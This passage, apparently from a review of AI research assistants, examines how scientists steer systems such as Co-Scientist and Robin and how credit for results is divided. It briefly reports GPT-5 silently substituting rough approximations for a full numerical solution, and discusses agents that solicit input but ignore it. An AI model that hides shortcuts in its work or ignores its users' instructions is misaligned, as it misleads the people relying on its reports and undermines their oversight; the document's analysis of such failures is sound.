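Suppose the system plans to measure cell growth after 24 hours, but the scientist knows the drug takes two days to work. In a chat, the scientist would explain this and rely on the agent to revise the plan correctly. If the plan is in an editable file, the scientist can change "24" to "72" directly, and the next module reads the new number. No agent has to interpret the correction at that step, though a later agent could still misunderstand the plan as a whole.

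An edit affects only later phases. If the scientist replaces the hypothesis after the literature review, the review still covers the old hypothesis. Some systems reduce this problem by letting users return to an earlier phase and rerun it. Emami and colleagues also mention systems that link each figure to the code that produced it, which helps users identify which phase to return to.

Direct editing works best for faults the scientist can fix in a few words. A vague hypothesis may need a new mechanism, in which case it is easier to describe the problem and let an agent try again.

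### Following one comment through Co-Scientist

The prompts and pseudocode that Gottweis and colleagues published suggest that what a scientist adds during a run affects different parts of Co-Scientist, depending on the kind of input:

| The scientist's input | Where it would enter | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| A review of one hypothesis | The material that the judge reads about that hypothesis | The result of that hypothesis's later matches |
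| A seed hypothesis | The tournament, with a rating of 1200 | Other hypotheses' ratings, and new hypotheses if the seed ranks highly |
| A revised goal or preference | The research plan configuration | Most of the agents' prompts |

Suppose the top-ranked hypothesis in a search for ALS drugs proposes a drug that the scientist's laboratory has already tried. The scientist comments that the laboratory gave the drug to mice last year and almost none of it reached the brain. Nobody has published this result, so the Reflection agent could not have found it.

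The comment alone doesn't lower the hypothesis's rating. In the pseudocode, ratings change after matches, so the hypothesis stays in first place until it loses matches.

The judge's prompt for the next match has blanks for the reviews of both hypotheses and for any notes, and the scientist's comment could go in either. But the prompt has no separate blank for a human's comment, and no rule that a first-hand result counts for more than an automatic review. If the Reflection agent has praised the drug for entering the brain easily, the judge has to choose between that review and the scientist's comment. The published prompts therefore don't show how much weight the comment gets.

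A comment may be more useful if it gives a reason instead of a score. One of the judge's prompts includes an instruction to disregard scores in the reviews, so a verdict of "3 out of 10" might have no effect. A reason such as "almost none reached the brain in mice" gives the judge something to compare with the other hypothesis.

Even if the judge always accepts the objection, the ranking takes time to change. Suppose the hypothesis has a rating of 1400 and faces opponents rated 1300. With the update constant *K* at 32, it would have to lose six matches in a row before its rating dropped below 1300. A comment made shortly before a run ends might barely affect the order of the shortlist.

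In the meantime, the Evolution agent can build on the hypothesis, because it still ranks near the top. The new version might keep the same drug and change only the experiment. The Reflection agent then reviews this version separately, so the scientist should check whether the objection appears in the new review and repeat it if it doesn't.

An objection to one drug influences hypotheses about other drugs only if the Meta-review agent includes it in its summary of recurring criticisms. The agent may leave out an objection raised once about one drug, but it would probably include the same objection if it were raised about five.

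The scientist can avoid much of this uncertainty by turning the objection into a preference, such as "the drug should pass easily from the blood into the brain". Both of the judge's prompts include the preferences, so this one would apply to every match from then on. But it would also apply to hypotheses the scientist hasn't thought about, and could count against a drug that doesn't need to pass from the blood into the brain because doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord.

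The system can also follow a bad comment. Bao and colleagues found that scientists are more willing to pursue hypotheses similar to their own, so a scientist who praises whatever looks familiar may steer the search back towards ideas they already had. Comments that state a fact or a practical limit are less likely to do this than comments about which ideas seem exciting. Losing hypotheses stay in Co-Scientist's pool, so a scientist who later doubts a comment can reread the hypotheses it lowered in the ranking.

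### Editing the plan

Some systems, such as the chemistry assistant Organa, let people criticise a plan before any agent starts work. In the MAPPS system, people approve each step, so they can catch a mistake before the next step builds on it. However, somebody has to be available throughout the run.

*MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a system that lets a mathematician edit each part of a plan separately. The mathematician states a proposition to prove, and the system suggests several strategies. The mathematician can edit, merge or discard these before choosing one to develop. In a tournament such as Co-Scientist's, a language model would do most of the selection.

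The system then displays the argument as a flowchart. Each node has a plain-language description of its purpose and a status of open, in progress or verified. The mathematician can pick a node and have an agent try to prove its claim, while keeping control of the overall argument. The chart separates the steps, so a mathematician who doubts one can see which part of the plan to question.

*AI co-mathematician* describes a system that places more emphasis on the user's goals and how they change. In the sample session, a mathematician uploads a paper about the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. They ask for upper bounds on the variants in the paper.

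Before starting on a proof, the project coordinator, the agent that deals directly with the user, points out that a mathematician has already settled the classic version but that two variants are open. It asks whether the user wants to work on one or both, and whether the aim is to prove that a known lower bound is the best possible or to establish any new upper bound, which would be less demanding.

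After the user answers, the coordinator writes a central research question and a list of goals. The user asks for changes to the wording, the coordinator makes them, and the user formally approves the result. The coordinator waits for this approval before assigning work on three goals: reviewing the literature, building the software for the calculation, and running the search.

Each goal gets its own workstream, run by another coordinating agent. That agent receives the approved research question, the relevant goal and any extra instructions from the project coordinator. The user's wording therefore goes directly to the agents responsible for the work, and the user can later check a workstream's results against the text they approved.

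The user can revise the direction at any time by writing to the project coordinator, which can pass the request to a running workstream or start a new one. If the agents get stuck, the coordinator reports the obstacle and asks the user for help. The system also keeps a permanent record of failed goals and abandoned strategies, which the user can check when changing direction and the agents can use when planning new work.

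The results appear in a working paper with margin notes that show where a claim came from or flag a step the reviewing agents still dispute. This gives the user a better starting point than a long chat history, because the notes point to the parts of the argument most likely to need a human decision.

Dealing with one coordinator has drawbacks. By default the system hides the other agents' detailed activity, and a request may pass through two agents before it reaches the one that acts on it. Either could lose part of the request by rewording it. Users can open a workstream to see the details, which is worth doing after an important correction.

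### Interrupting a run

An interruption is useful only if its effect lasts. A language model works from the text in its prompt, and in a long run the software has to shorten or drop older text, so a correction made in the first hour could be missing from the prompt by the tenth.

In freephdlabor, the user can interrupt in real time, and the system saves the correction as text in the agents' persistent memory, where it can influence their work after the conversation ends. Temporary instructions can persist too. If a scientist tells the agents to use a small sample during a trial run, someone has to remove that entry before the full analysis. EvoScientist, which learns its users' preferences across sessions, could similarly carry a preference for cheap experiments into a project with a larger budget.

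InterDeepResearch, the interruptible web-research tool from Pan and colleagues, treats the whole investigation as a growing collection of information:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*i*ₜ₊₁}

Here *I*ₜ is everything collected by step *t*, and *i*ₜ₊₁ is the new item, which could be a search result, a web page, a summary or a message from the user. Either the agent or the user takes the next action, based on the earlier actions and the information collected so far. An interruption counts as an action, and its message is added to the collection, so the agent can use it at every later step.

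By that description, the user's message is one item among possibly hundreds. The system shortens the material it gives the language model to fit the model's limit. The message keeps its influence only if it remains after this shortening and the agent treats it as an instruction, unlike the web pages around it.

One person Pan and colleagues interviewed wanted to interrupt an agent to keep it from getting stuck in details and have it explore more broadly, and also to make it concentrate on a promising lead that turned up. Other interviewees suggested pausing the research, changing the priority of different directions or adding a requirement.

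They also said that existing tools didn't show enough of the process for them to recognise when to step in, which limits how useful a stop button can be. One could see that the tool was searching or reading a page, but not what it was looking for.

Few scientists will watch a 12-hour run, even when the display is good. Emami and colleagues point out that interrupting coding agents works only if someone monitors them continuously or the agents know when to ask for help, and the agent in their experiment almost never asked.

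Scheduled stops are a compromise. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in the theory of machine learning. Early versions kept revising after the main results were good enough, which wasted money and sometimes made the paper worse. The current version has fixed checkpoints. When the system judges further work would add little, its instructions encourage it to stop, show the current state and ask the researcher for direction.

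The system also saves its intermediate outputs as named files, including the research plan, the literature review and an assessment of the results. A researcher can therefore inspect a checkpoint without reading the agents' conversations, and can resume from a saved stage after finding a fault.

### Whether feedback improves the research

Agent Laboratory can run with or without human feedback, which allows a direct comparison. Its agents review the literature, run experiments and write a report, either on their own in autonomous mode or with guidance from people along the way in co-pilot mode. Abdelmoneum and colleagues cite Agent Laboratory's finding that human guidance improves the quality of the research, and *AgentRxiv* restates it.

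*Agent Laboratory* (2025) also reports that automated reviewers' scores did not predict human reviewers' scores, so a developer who used an automated reviewer to measure the benefit of feedback could misjudge it.

When agents do better in co-pilot mode, it may be because the person supplies knowledge the agents lack, or simply because each comment makes them revise their work again. To separate these two causes, researchers could compare expert comments with the same number of generic requests to check and improve the draft. If the generic requests worked just as well, developers could automate them.

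Two case studies from Emami and colleagues include feedback that a generic request probably couldn't replace. In the first, a complexity theorist used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem over eight prompts. The model drafted a plan and a manuscript and expanded the proofs. The theorist corrected a false assumption in one of the supporting results and noticed that the model had left out relevant earlier work.

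In the second, a physicist worked with GPT-5 on a model of how burning spreads through thermonuclear fuel. GPT-5 turned the physicist's idea into equations and code. The physicist adjusted the physical conditions by hand until the simulation produced interesting behaviour. They also recognised when results were only noise, and rejected rough approximations that GPT-5 had used in place of a full numerical solution without mentioning it.

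Both experts used general-purpose models through a chat or editing interface, so the cases don't test any of the co-scientist systems. They are also published successes, chosen to illustrate how people and AI can work together. In both cases, the most valuable comments depended on noticing something the model hadn't mentioned. A less experienced researcher with the same interface might have approved the approximation.

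Emami and colleagues offer a simple way to weigh such benefits against the effort:

*U* = *CA* − *CD*

*CA*, the collaboration advantage, compares the team's performance with that of its best member working alone. *CD*, the collaboration disadvantage, is the burden of working together, including the demands on the scientist's attention and the computing used for messages. The overall value of the collaboration, *U*, is *CA* minus *CD*.

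Suppose that, on some common scale, a scientist's proposals score 60, the system's score 70, and their joint proposals score 76, which is 6 points better than the system's alone. If the scientist has to read dozens of updates, and the time this takes is worth 9 points, the collaboration has an overall value of −3, even though its proposals are the best of the three. If the system asks for only two important decisions, and these take time worth 4 points, the overall value is 2. The hard part is putting the quality of a hypothesis and an hour of a scientist's time on the same scale, and the formula doesn't show how to do that.

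The model draws on *Collaborative Gym* (Shao and colleagues, 2024), a framework for building and evaluating agents that work with people. Under its strict standard, a team has a collaboration advantage (*CA*) only if the joint result is better than either side could achieve alone. An agent that saves a scientist a week has helped, but it can still fail this test. The researchers note that studies have rarely found teams of people and AI that meet the standard. They suggest this may be partly due to a shortage of studies, since experiments with people are expensive and developers have more incentive to work on autonomous systems.

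A team can also do worse than its best member. *Multi-agent teams hold experts back* (Pappu et al., 2026) reports this problem in teams of AI agents, so the result may not carry over to a human expert who comments on agents' work. But the same thing could happen in Co-Scientist if the judge treats a specialist's objection as one opinion among several and picks a hypothesis that satisfies most of them. The scientist's feedback would then have little effect on the outcome, even though the system had read it.

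One way to reduce the work of giving feedback without losing its value is to make each intervention more effective. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that turning a strong idea into a solid paper on machine-learning theory still often takes around 1,000 prompts, if it is possible at all. They want to cut this to ten interventions and shorten the researcher's instructions from about a million tokens to about a thousand, or roughly 100 tokens (75 words) per intervention.

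Ten is a design target, and the researchers don't claim that the system can certify its own results. They leave it to people to judge novelty, correctness and citation accuracy, and to decide whether to publish. The scientist using the system also supplies the hypothesis, so the most important decision about direction comes before the first of the ten.

A scientist with so few interventions has to choose when to use them. It is probably best to use the first one or two on the plan, because a correction there affects everything that follows. It also seems sensible to save a few for the first results, when the scientist may find, as the Stanford geneticist did, that the system has overlooked something in the data.

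## Choosing which hypotheses to test

A system can generate hypotheses much faster than a laboratory can test them, so at the end of a run someone has to choose which ones to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. In the best-known successes, scientists and software took turns narrowing the options, so a good result could reflect the system's ranking, the scientists' choices or both.

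### Drugs for leukaemia

An expert clinician asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat leukaemia. Oncologists chose five of its top 30 suggestions to test. Gottweis and colleagues report that three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

Work on the prompt took less than an hour, and the final review took about three. If the review covered all 30 drugs, it took about six minutes per drug, compared with about half an hour per idea for the reviewers in Si and colleagues' 2024 study. The oncologists were probably relying on what they already knew about the drugs, which is a good reason to have specialists do this job. Four hours is therefore a poor estimate of how long the same work would take a laboratory without such specialists.

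The second round was meant to be harder because it was for drugs with no earlier evidence that they worked against this leukaemia. The oncologists chose three, and one, the unapproved compound KIRA6, worked.

| | Drugs chosen | Drugs that worked | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Second round, no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1% to 91% |

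The lower success rate in the second round could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the system does worse without earlier evidence to draw on. Four of the eight drugs succeeded, and if those four were spread at random across the two rounds, at least three would fall in the first round half the time.

These were also tests on cells in a dish, where many drugs do harm at a high enough dose. A success means the drug is worth testing further, for example to see whether it harms leukaemia cells at a dose that healthy cells can survive.

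### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford University, wanted to know whether epigenomic changes contribute to it. These changes are chemical and affect how active a gene is without altering the DNA sequence. In his prompt to Co-Scientist, he named this subject and explained that his laboratory would test any answer in its liver organoids (small three-dimensional cultures grown from human stem cells). He told Dolan (2025, *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*) that the published work used one carefully prepared prompt and one response, though he thinks most questions need several exchanges.

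The response proposed three types of protein as targets: histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Peltz chose two more epigenomic targets himself after reading the literature. The laboratory then tested drugs against all five, as described by Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*:

| Target | Proposed by | Drugs tested | Effect on fibrosis |
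|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked it without harming the cells |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked it without harming the cells |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction, and toxic to the cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction |

Two of the system's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. Of these laboratory cases, this is the only one that compared people's choices with the system's in the same experiment, and Peltz deserves credit for publishing a comparison he lost. However, if two of the five targets were going to work no matter who chose them, randomly labeling three targets "Co-Scientist" and two "Peltz" would give Co-Scientist both working targets 30% of the time.

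Peltz's picks may not have been his best guesses either. According to Dolan, he chose them because they had more published support. EZH2 inhibitors, for example, had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The comparison therefore tested Co-Scientist more against a target's popularity in the literature than against an expert's intuition.

The organoid tests could also have underestimated some targets. The organoids contain no immune cells, which Guan and colleagues say play an important part in many liver diseases, so a drug that works in mice partly through the immune system could look useless. The laboratory also added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, the protein that triggers the scarring, so the experiment measured prevention, but most patients who need treatment already have scars. Peltz told Dolan that his group is now testing whether vorinostat works on established fibrosis.

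Vorinostat is the most promising of these drugs because US regulators have already approved it for cancer. It reduced TGFβ's effects on chromatin, the packaging of DNA in the cell, by 91%. Two inhibitors that the laboratory already knew to work reduced these effects by 94% and 100%.

Vorinostat wasn't an entirely new idea for treating fibrosis. Peltz searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis. Seven mentioned vorinostat, and only two of those had studied it as a treatment for fibrosis. Guan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents. The system drew attention to a lead that almost everyone had overlooked, which may be as useful to a doctor looking for treatments as a new idea.

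Accounts differ on who cut the list to three hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues write that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses. Google DeepMind (2026) says Peltz asked Co-Scientist to propose three candidates. Guan and colleagues present the three targets as the system's suggestion and don't mention experts selecting them. If experts picked the three from a longer list, they deserve some of the credit for the two successes.

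### An unpublished answer about bacteria

In the antimicrobial-resistance case, nobody had to choose which hypothesis to test because the experiments were already finished. When Google asked microbiologists at Imperial College London to try the system, José Penadés and his colleagues gave it a question they had already explored in the laboratory, according to the college's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The question was how shell-building islands of bacterial DNA come to exist across different species. Elements like these can move genes between bacteria, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads.

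Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses and ranked the one about the tails of many different phages first. That hypothesis closely matched what the team had found, which was that the shells leave the cell without tails and pick them up from phages of several species.

This is better evidence about the ranking than the drug cases, because the right answer existed before the system ranked anything. But if one of the five hypotheses was correct, a random order would still put it first a fifth of the time. Writing the correct hypothesis was probably harder than ranking it first.

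Press coverage in 2025 objected that the literature the team supplied already contained much of the answer. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Tiago Costa, one of the microbiologists, gave the system the research question, the introduction and the list of references. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told the magazine she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge.

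The wording of the question may also have helped. The question was how elements that make a shell enter other species, and someone who knows that phages inject DNA through their tails could reasonably ask where these shells get tails. If the introduction came from the manuscript about the discovery, whoever wrote it already knew the answer and could have unintentionally included the relevant facts and left out the distracting ones.

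The researchers reply that the system couldn't have read the result, because they had kept it unpublished while a patent was pending. That rules out copying but doesn't answer the objection that the system could have assembled the answer from published parts. A stronger reply is that Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, also put the question to other language models, and Dolan reports that none produced the correct hypothesis. If those models had the same literature, the answer can't have been obvious from it. Giving the same material to microbiologists who hadn't heard the result would show how hard it is for people to reach the hypothesis.

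Assembling published facts in the right way is a large part of science, so the objection is less damaging than it first sounds. It matters more for the claim that the system did in days what took people a decade, because the team's years included the experiments that showed the answer was right, which Co-Scientist did not do.

The researchers assessed all five hypotheses and say that some of the lower-ranked ones opened new lines of research in their laboratories. If they had tested only the top hypothesis, they would have got the right answer but missed these new lines of research.

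### Robin's drugs for macular degeneration

Scientists using Robin chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, and Robin chose the laboratory test and ranked the drugs. The scientists then tested Robin's top five, including Y-27632, which worked.

Testing candidates in ranked order from the top makes it easier to see what the ranking contributed, because experts don't choose candidates from further down the list. In the leukaemia study, the oncologists could have chosen all five drugs from the bottom half of the top 30, and the success rate would be just as impressive.

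People still did the laboratory work, and Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, analysed the results. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. Misreading the data is a separate risk from choosing the wrong drugs, because it could make a good drug appear to fail or a useless one appear to work.

Ripasudil, the main candidate, blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, so when Robin proposed it, the search had narrowed to a type of drug that had already succeeded once. Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease, though doctors already use it for other purposes. They describe Robin as the first AI system to discover and validate a treatment candidate autonomously, but the validation was only in cells. Nature Asia (2026) notes that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and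 clinical trials.

### Manuscripts and data analyses

The AI Scientist-v2's developers chose its most promising ideas and manuscripts by hand before submitting three papers to a machine-learning workshop, where one passed peer review.

The one-in-three acceptance rate is for manuscripts that people had already filtered. Suppose a system writes 40 manuscripts and two are good enough for a workshop. Three chosen at random would include at least one good one about 15% of the time, while a researcher who always recognised good work would include one every time. One acceptance in three could therefore come from a system whose manuscripts are mostly good or from a careful researcher choosing among mostly bad ones. To tell which, a reader needs to know how many manuscripts the researchers rejected and why.

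OpenScientist tests its hypotheses on existing data, which takes minutes instead of months. Roberts and colleagues describe four clinical case studies in their March 2026 preprint. The researchers chose the questions and datasets, and specialists in each field judged whether the system had made novel discoveries.

Scripps AI Enablement describes a study of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in which the system generated hypotheses about different stages of the disease that held up in a separate group of 162 patients. The system was also given randomised data and correctly rejected the patterns it found there. This second check is more interesting because it shows what the system does when there is nothing to discover. Most of the laboratory cases lack such a check.

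The Alzheimer's study repeated an analysis that people had planned in advance, so it tested whether OpenScientist could carry out a plan more than whether it could choose a good hypothesis. OpenScientist finished in 40 minutes what had taken people several weeks, not counting the time experts spent correcting the instructions.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

The leukaemia result shows the problem most clearly. Three of five drugs worked, but how much of this was due to Co-Scientist's ranking depends on the 25 drugs that the oncologists didn't choose. Here are three possibilities:

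| Drugs in the top 30 that would have worked | Successes expected from five random picks | What the oncologists added |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | Nothing |
| 12 | 2 | One extra success, perhaps by luck |
| 3 | 0.5 | Nearly everything, since they found all three |

In the first case, a laboratory could have saved three hours of expert time by choosing at random. In the second, random picks would do at least as well as the oncologists about 30% of the time. In the third, random picks would find all three working drugs about once in 400 attempts, so the oncologists must have known something that the ranking didn't reflect. The published result of three out of five is consistent with all three cases.

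Even the first case wouldn't prove that the ranking was good. If 60% of existing cancer drugs inhibit leukaemia cells at the doses used, a random list of 30 would also contain about 18 that work. Judging the list requires comparing its drugs with drugs that were not on it.

Experts can also make the results worse. The oncologists may have rejected the best drug in the top 30 because it was unfamiliar to them, and nobody would know without testing it.

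A laboratory deciding how to use such a system needs to know whether its success came mostly from the experts or from the ranking. If it came mostly from the experts, a group without a leukaemia specialist shouldn't expect similar results from the same software. Peltz's opinion supports this possibility. He told Dolan that the output is most valuable to experts in the area because they can best assess it. If the success came mostly from the ranking, the group could test the top-ranked hypotheses, as Robin's developers did, and spend the experts' time on something else.

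DeepScientist's developers tested randomly chosen ideas, but they worked in machine learning, where a test needs only computing time. Biologists who did the same would have to pay to test drugs they expect to fail.

### A test that would divide it

The design needs hypotheses that the system ranked highly and others that it didn't, and within each group some that an expert would pick and some that the expert would pass over. For a drug search, it could work like this:

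1. Take the system's 60 top-ranked drugs, and draw another 60 at random from the rest of the drugs it could have chosen.
2. Have the system write a one-page proposal for every drug in the same format, so that the style doesn't reveal the source.
3. Give specialists the two sets without saying which is which, and ask them to pick the 30 most promising drugs from each.
4. Test all 120, with code numbers in place of names, at doses and with a definition of success that everyone agreed beforehand.

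Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Specialists picked it | Specialists passed it over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked drugs | 15 of 30 worked | 12 of 30 worked | 45% |
| Randomly drawn drugs | 6 of 30 worked | 3 of 30 worked | 15% |
| Total | 35% | 25% | |

A drug that is neither top-ranked nor picked by the specialists works 10% of the time. Being top-ranked adds 30 percentage points and being picked adds 10, each regardless of the other, so drugs that are both top-ranked and picked work 50% of the time. A study that tested only those drugs would report 15 successes out of 30, and readers could not tell that the ranking contributed three times as much as the specialists' choice.

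The benefits of ranking and specialist selection might not simply add together. If the specialists' picks did better only among the random drugs, the ranking would already reflect most of what the specialists know. If they did better only among the top-ranked drugs, the specialists would be catching errors in the ranking, and combining the two would work best.

With 120 drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the ranking's effect is about 15 to 45 points, so the study could show that the ranking helps. The interval for the specialists' effect runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 25, so the study could not show whether they helped. The study would need roughly 600 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

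That is too many for most laboratories, but 120 is possible for a test on cells. Guan and colleagues tested 25 drugs on more than 16,000 organoids. A laboratory that has already screened hundreds of drugs but not yet published the results has a cheaper option. It can have the system and the specialists choose from that set, so nobody has to run a new experiment.

Researchers could add a third group of drugs that specialists choose without seeing the system's output, as Peltz did with his two targets. This would also test whether scientists choose better with the system than alone. The specialists should name the drugs they would really test, since a list of the best-supported drugs in the literature is too easy to beat.

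### How to read a shortlist

A scientist who can't run such a study can still learn something from each project. Before opening the shortlist, they should write down the two or three hypotheses they would test without it, because it is difficult to remember afterwards what they would have thought. This takes little effort and gives them a baseline to compare the system's hypotheses against.

A list of hypotheses can contain fewer ideas than entries. The three BRD4 inhibitors in the fibrosis study were all based on the same idea, so if BRD4 had been the wrong target, all three would probably have failed. Grouping the hypotheses by mechanism shows how many different ideas the laboratory would be testing. If the three highest-ranked drugs all belong to one group, it may be better to test one drug from each of three groups.

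For each hypothesis that looks promising, the scientist should check how much of the literature cited for it actually supports it. Peltz read seven papers on vorinostat and fibrosis and found real support in only two. A system that counts mentions could easily treat all seven as evidence. The scientist should also ask whether the planned experiment could detect the proposed effect. For example, a drug that acts through immune cells will fail in a culture that has none.

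The hypotheses that aren't on the list deserve a few questions too:

- How many did the system generate, and how many did it compare only once or twice?
- Which ones did the safety screen, the duplicate check or a person remove before the ranking?
- Which hypotheses came just below the cut-off, and do the judge's reasons for each loss apply to this laboratory?
- Is there a well-known explanation that doesn't appear anywhere, and did the system consider it?

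Sometimes the most informative explanation is one that a specialist expected but doesn't find among the top-ranked hypotheses. If the system never proposed it, the goal may have accidentally excluded it. If the system proposed it but ranked it 40th, the judge's reasons might reveal either a real weakness or a misunderstanding.

It also makes sense to reserve some tests for hypotheses that the system ranked low. A laboratory that can run ten tests might spend eight on its preferred hypotheses and choose the other two at random from further down the ranking. Two tests are too few to draw conclusions from, but after 15 projects the laboratory would have 30 results to compare with 120 from its usual choices. The random choice matters because a scientist who picks low-ranked hypotheses by hand will pick the ones they like.

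For every hypothesis on the shortlist, someone should record its rank, who chose or rejected it, the reason, and the result of any test, whether it succeeded or failed. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for better access to negative and unpublished results. A laboratory that keeps its own can give them to the system as background for the next goal.

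## Measuring how much steering the scientist keeps

A record of ranks, choices and test results shows who picked each hypothesis for the laboratory, but not whether the preferences and comments the scientist gave the system affected the list of hypotheses to pick from.

### Asking, changing and steering

A system can ask for input and ignore it, or act on it in the wrong way. Suppose a scientist is looking for drugs against liver fibrosis, and four of the top ten on the first list are tablets. The scientist adds a preference for tablets and runs the system again. These are three possible outcomes, with invented numbers:

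| Outcome | New hypotheses in the top ten | Tablets in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The system took the input but nothing changed | 0 | 4 |
| The list changed, but not as the scientist intended | 6 | 4 |
| The scientist steered the system | 6 | 9 |

In all three cases, the developer could truthfully say that the scientist was involved. Emami and colleagues made an agent ask before every action, which is an extreme case of the first outcome. Judged by the number of questions it asked, the agent would appear to consult people a great deal, although no person ever answered them.

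*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system designed to make its agents act on the scientist's decisions. Between rounds, the scientist can accept a proposed hypothesis, edit it, send it back with written comments or replace it with their own. The software then puts the chosen hypothesis into the prompt of the agent that directs the next round, with an instruction to test it, and keeps it there until the round ends. This makes the decision likely to have an effect, but someone still has to read the saved code and run record to confirm that the agents tested what the scientist meant.

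### Hours, words and interventions

Time is the easiest thing to measure. The leukaemia study's expert hours are useful for planning a project, but they measure effort rather than steering. A scientist might spend three hours repairing a data file and five minutes choosing the disease, but the choice of disease would affect the research more.

The developers of the Virtual Lab instead measured the share of words that came from the human researchers. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that this share was about 1% across all the conversations in the nanobody project. In Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025), James Zou, who led the work, estimates that he or his colleagues intervene about 1% of the time, which is a different measure from the share of words.

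The human share of words depends on how much the agents write. If humans wrote 1,000 words of a 100,000-word transcript, their share would be 1%. If the agents wrote twice as much and the humans gave the same instructions, that share would fall to about 0.5%, although the scientists' control would be the same. In their PREreview assessment of the Virtual Lab preprint, reviewers make the related objection that it is unclear how many of the agents' words were useful. They also point out that people had to correct errors in the agents' work and prompt the system from one stage of the design process to the next.

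The content of the words is more informative than the count. The humans chose the virus and set a budget limit that ruled out ideas too expensive to test in a laboratory. The agents decided to design nanobodies instead of ordinary antibodies, partly because smaller molecules are easier to model. That choice determined what the laboratory would make, and a human could have reversed it in a sentence. Since the Virtual Lab keeps a transcript of every meeting, a researcher could list the ten or so decisions that most affected the project and note who made each one. This would take longer than counting words, and people might disagree about which decisions to include, but it would come much closer to measuring who directed the project.

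Counting interventions has a similar problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what the company calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff use coding agents for much of this work. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that were estimated to take a person 4–8 hours.

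OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. That is plausible, but the figure shows only that people intervened, and some of those tasks might have succeeded without the intervention. It also doesn't distinguish fixing a file path from changing the research question. An automatic classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and the analysis excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

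A fall in the number of interventions would be just as hard to interpret, because the agents might have become better at following instructions or the researchers might have stopped checking.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This fits the company's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But planning takes few words, so the agents could still be making important plans.

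Emami and colleagues suggest measuring how much a person changes the agent's work by the edit distance between the agent's version and the final one. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "increases" to "decreases" takes two substitutions and can reverse a hypothesis, while reformatting the references might take hundreds of edits and leave the science unchanged. The researchers intended edit distance as a rough indicator of the burden on the scientist, and it measures burden better than it measures control.

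### Comparing the request with the response

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), proposes a more direct measure. It divides an agent's work at control points, which are moments when a person could change what happens next, such as a choice between two methods. At each one, the researchers would give an instruction and compare what the agent then does with what it should have done:

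*S* = E[sim(*τ*′, *τ*ᵤ)]

Here *τ*′ is the sequence of actions the agent takes after the instruction, and *τ*ᵤ is a reference sequence that follows the instruction as the user intended. The function sim measures their similarity, and E is the average over many control points and instructions. A high average means the agent usually does what people ask.

A second formula compares the agent's control points with those an expert would choose. An agent could score well on this formula but badly on the first, for example by asking questions when an expert would and then ignoring the answers.

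The main formula can give credit for work the agent would have done anyway. Suppose a scientist tells an agent to leave patients over 80 out of an analysis, and nine of the ten steps in the reference sequence match the agent's original plan. If similarity is the share of matching steps, an agent that ignores the instruction scores 0.9, the same as an agent that removes the patients but gets another step wrong. A fair test would therefore need the score without the instruction as a baseline, and would give more weight to the step the instruction addressed.

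Someone also has to write the reference sequence. This is feasible for a coding task with an expected result, but a scientist who asks for bolder hypotheses about ALS can't write the correct list in advance. Wang and colleagues propose the measure but don't apply it to any data, and they say researchers don't yet have enough examples of real human interventions to apply it at scale.

Emami and colleagues propose getting around the shortage by having a stronger language model play the scientist and measuring how well the agent uses that model's criticism. This test would be easy to repeat, but a simulated scientist can't contribute an unpublished result or knowledge of a laboratory's own data.

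### Who fills in the details of a goal

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) measured how much people and language models each contribute to the goals of a joint task. Their method, CoTrace, treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements that someone could check separately. For example, the outcome might be a one-day New York itinerary, with a rest after lunch as one requirement. A language model extracts the requirements from a conversation, then traces who introduced each one and what prompted it. In manual checks, these steps were more than 90% accurate.

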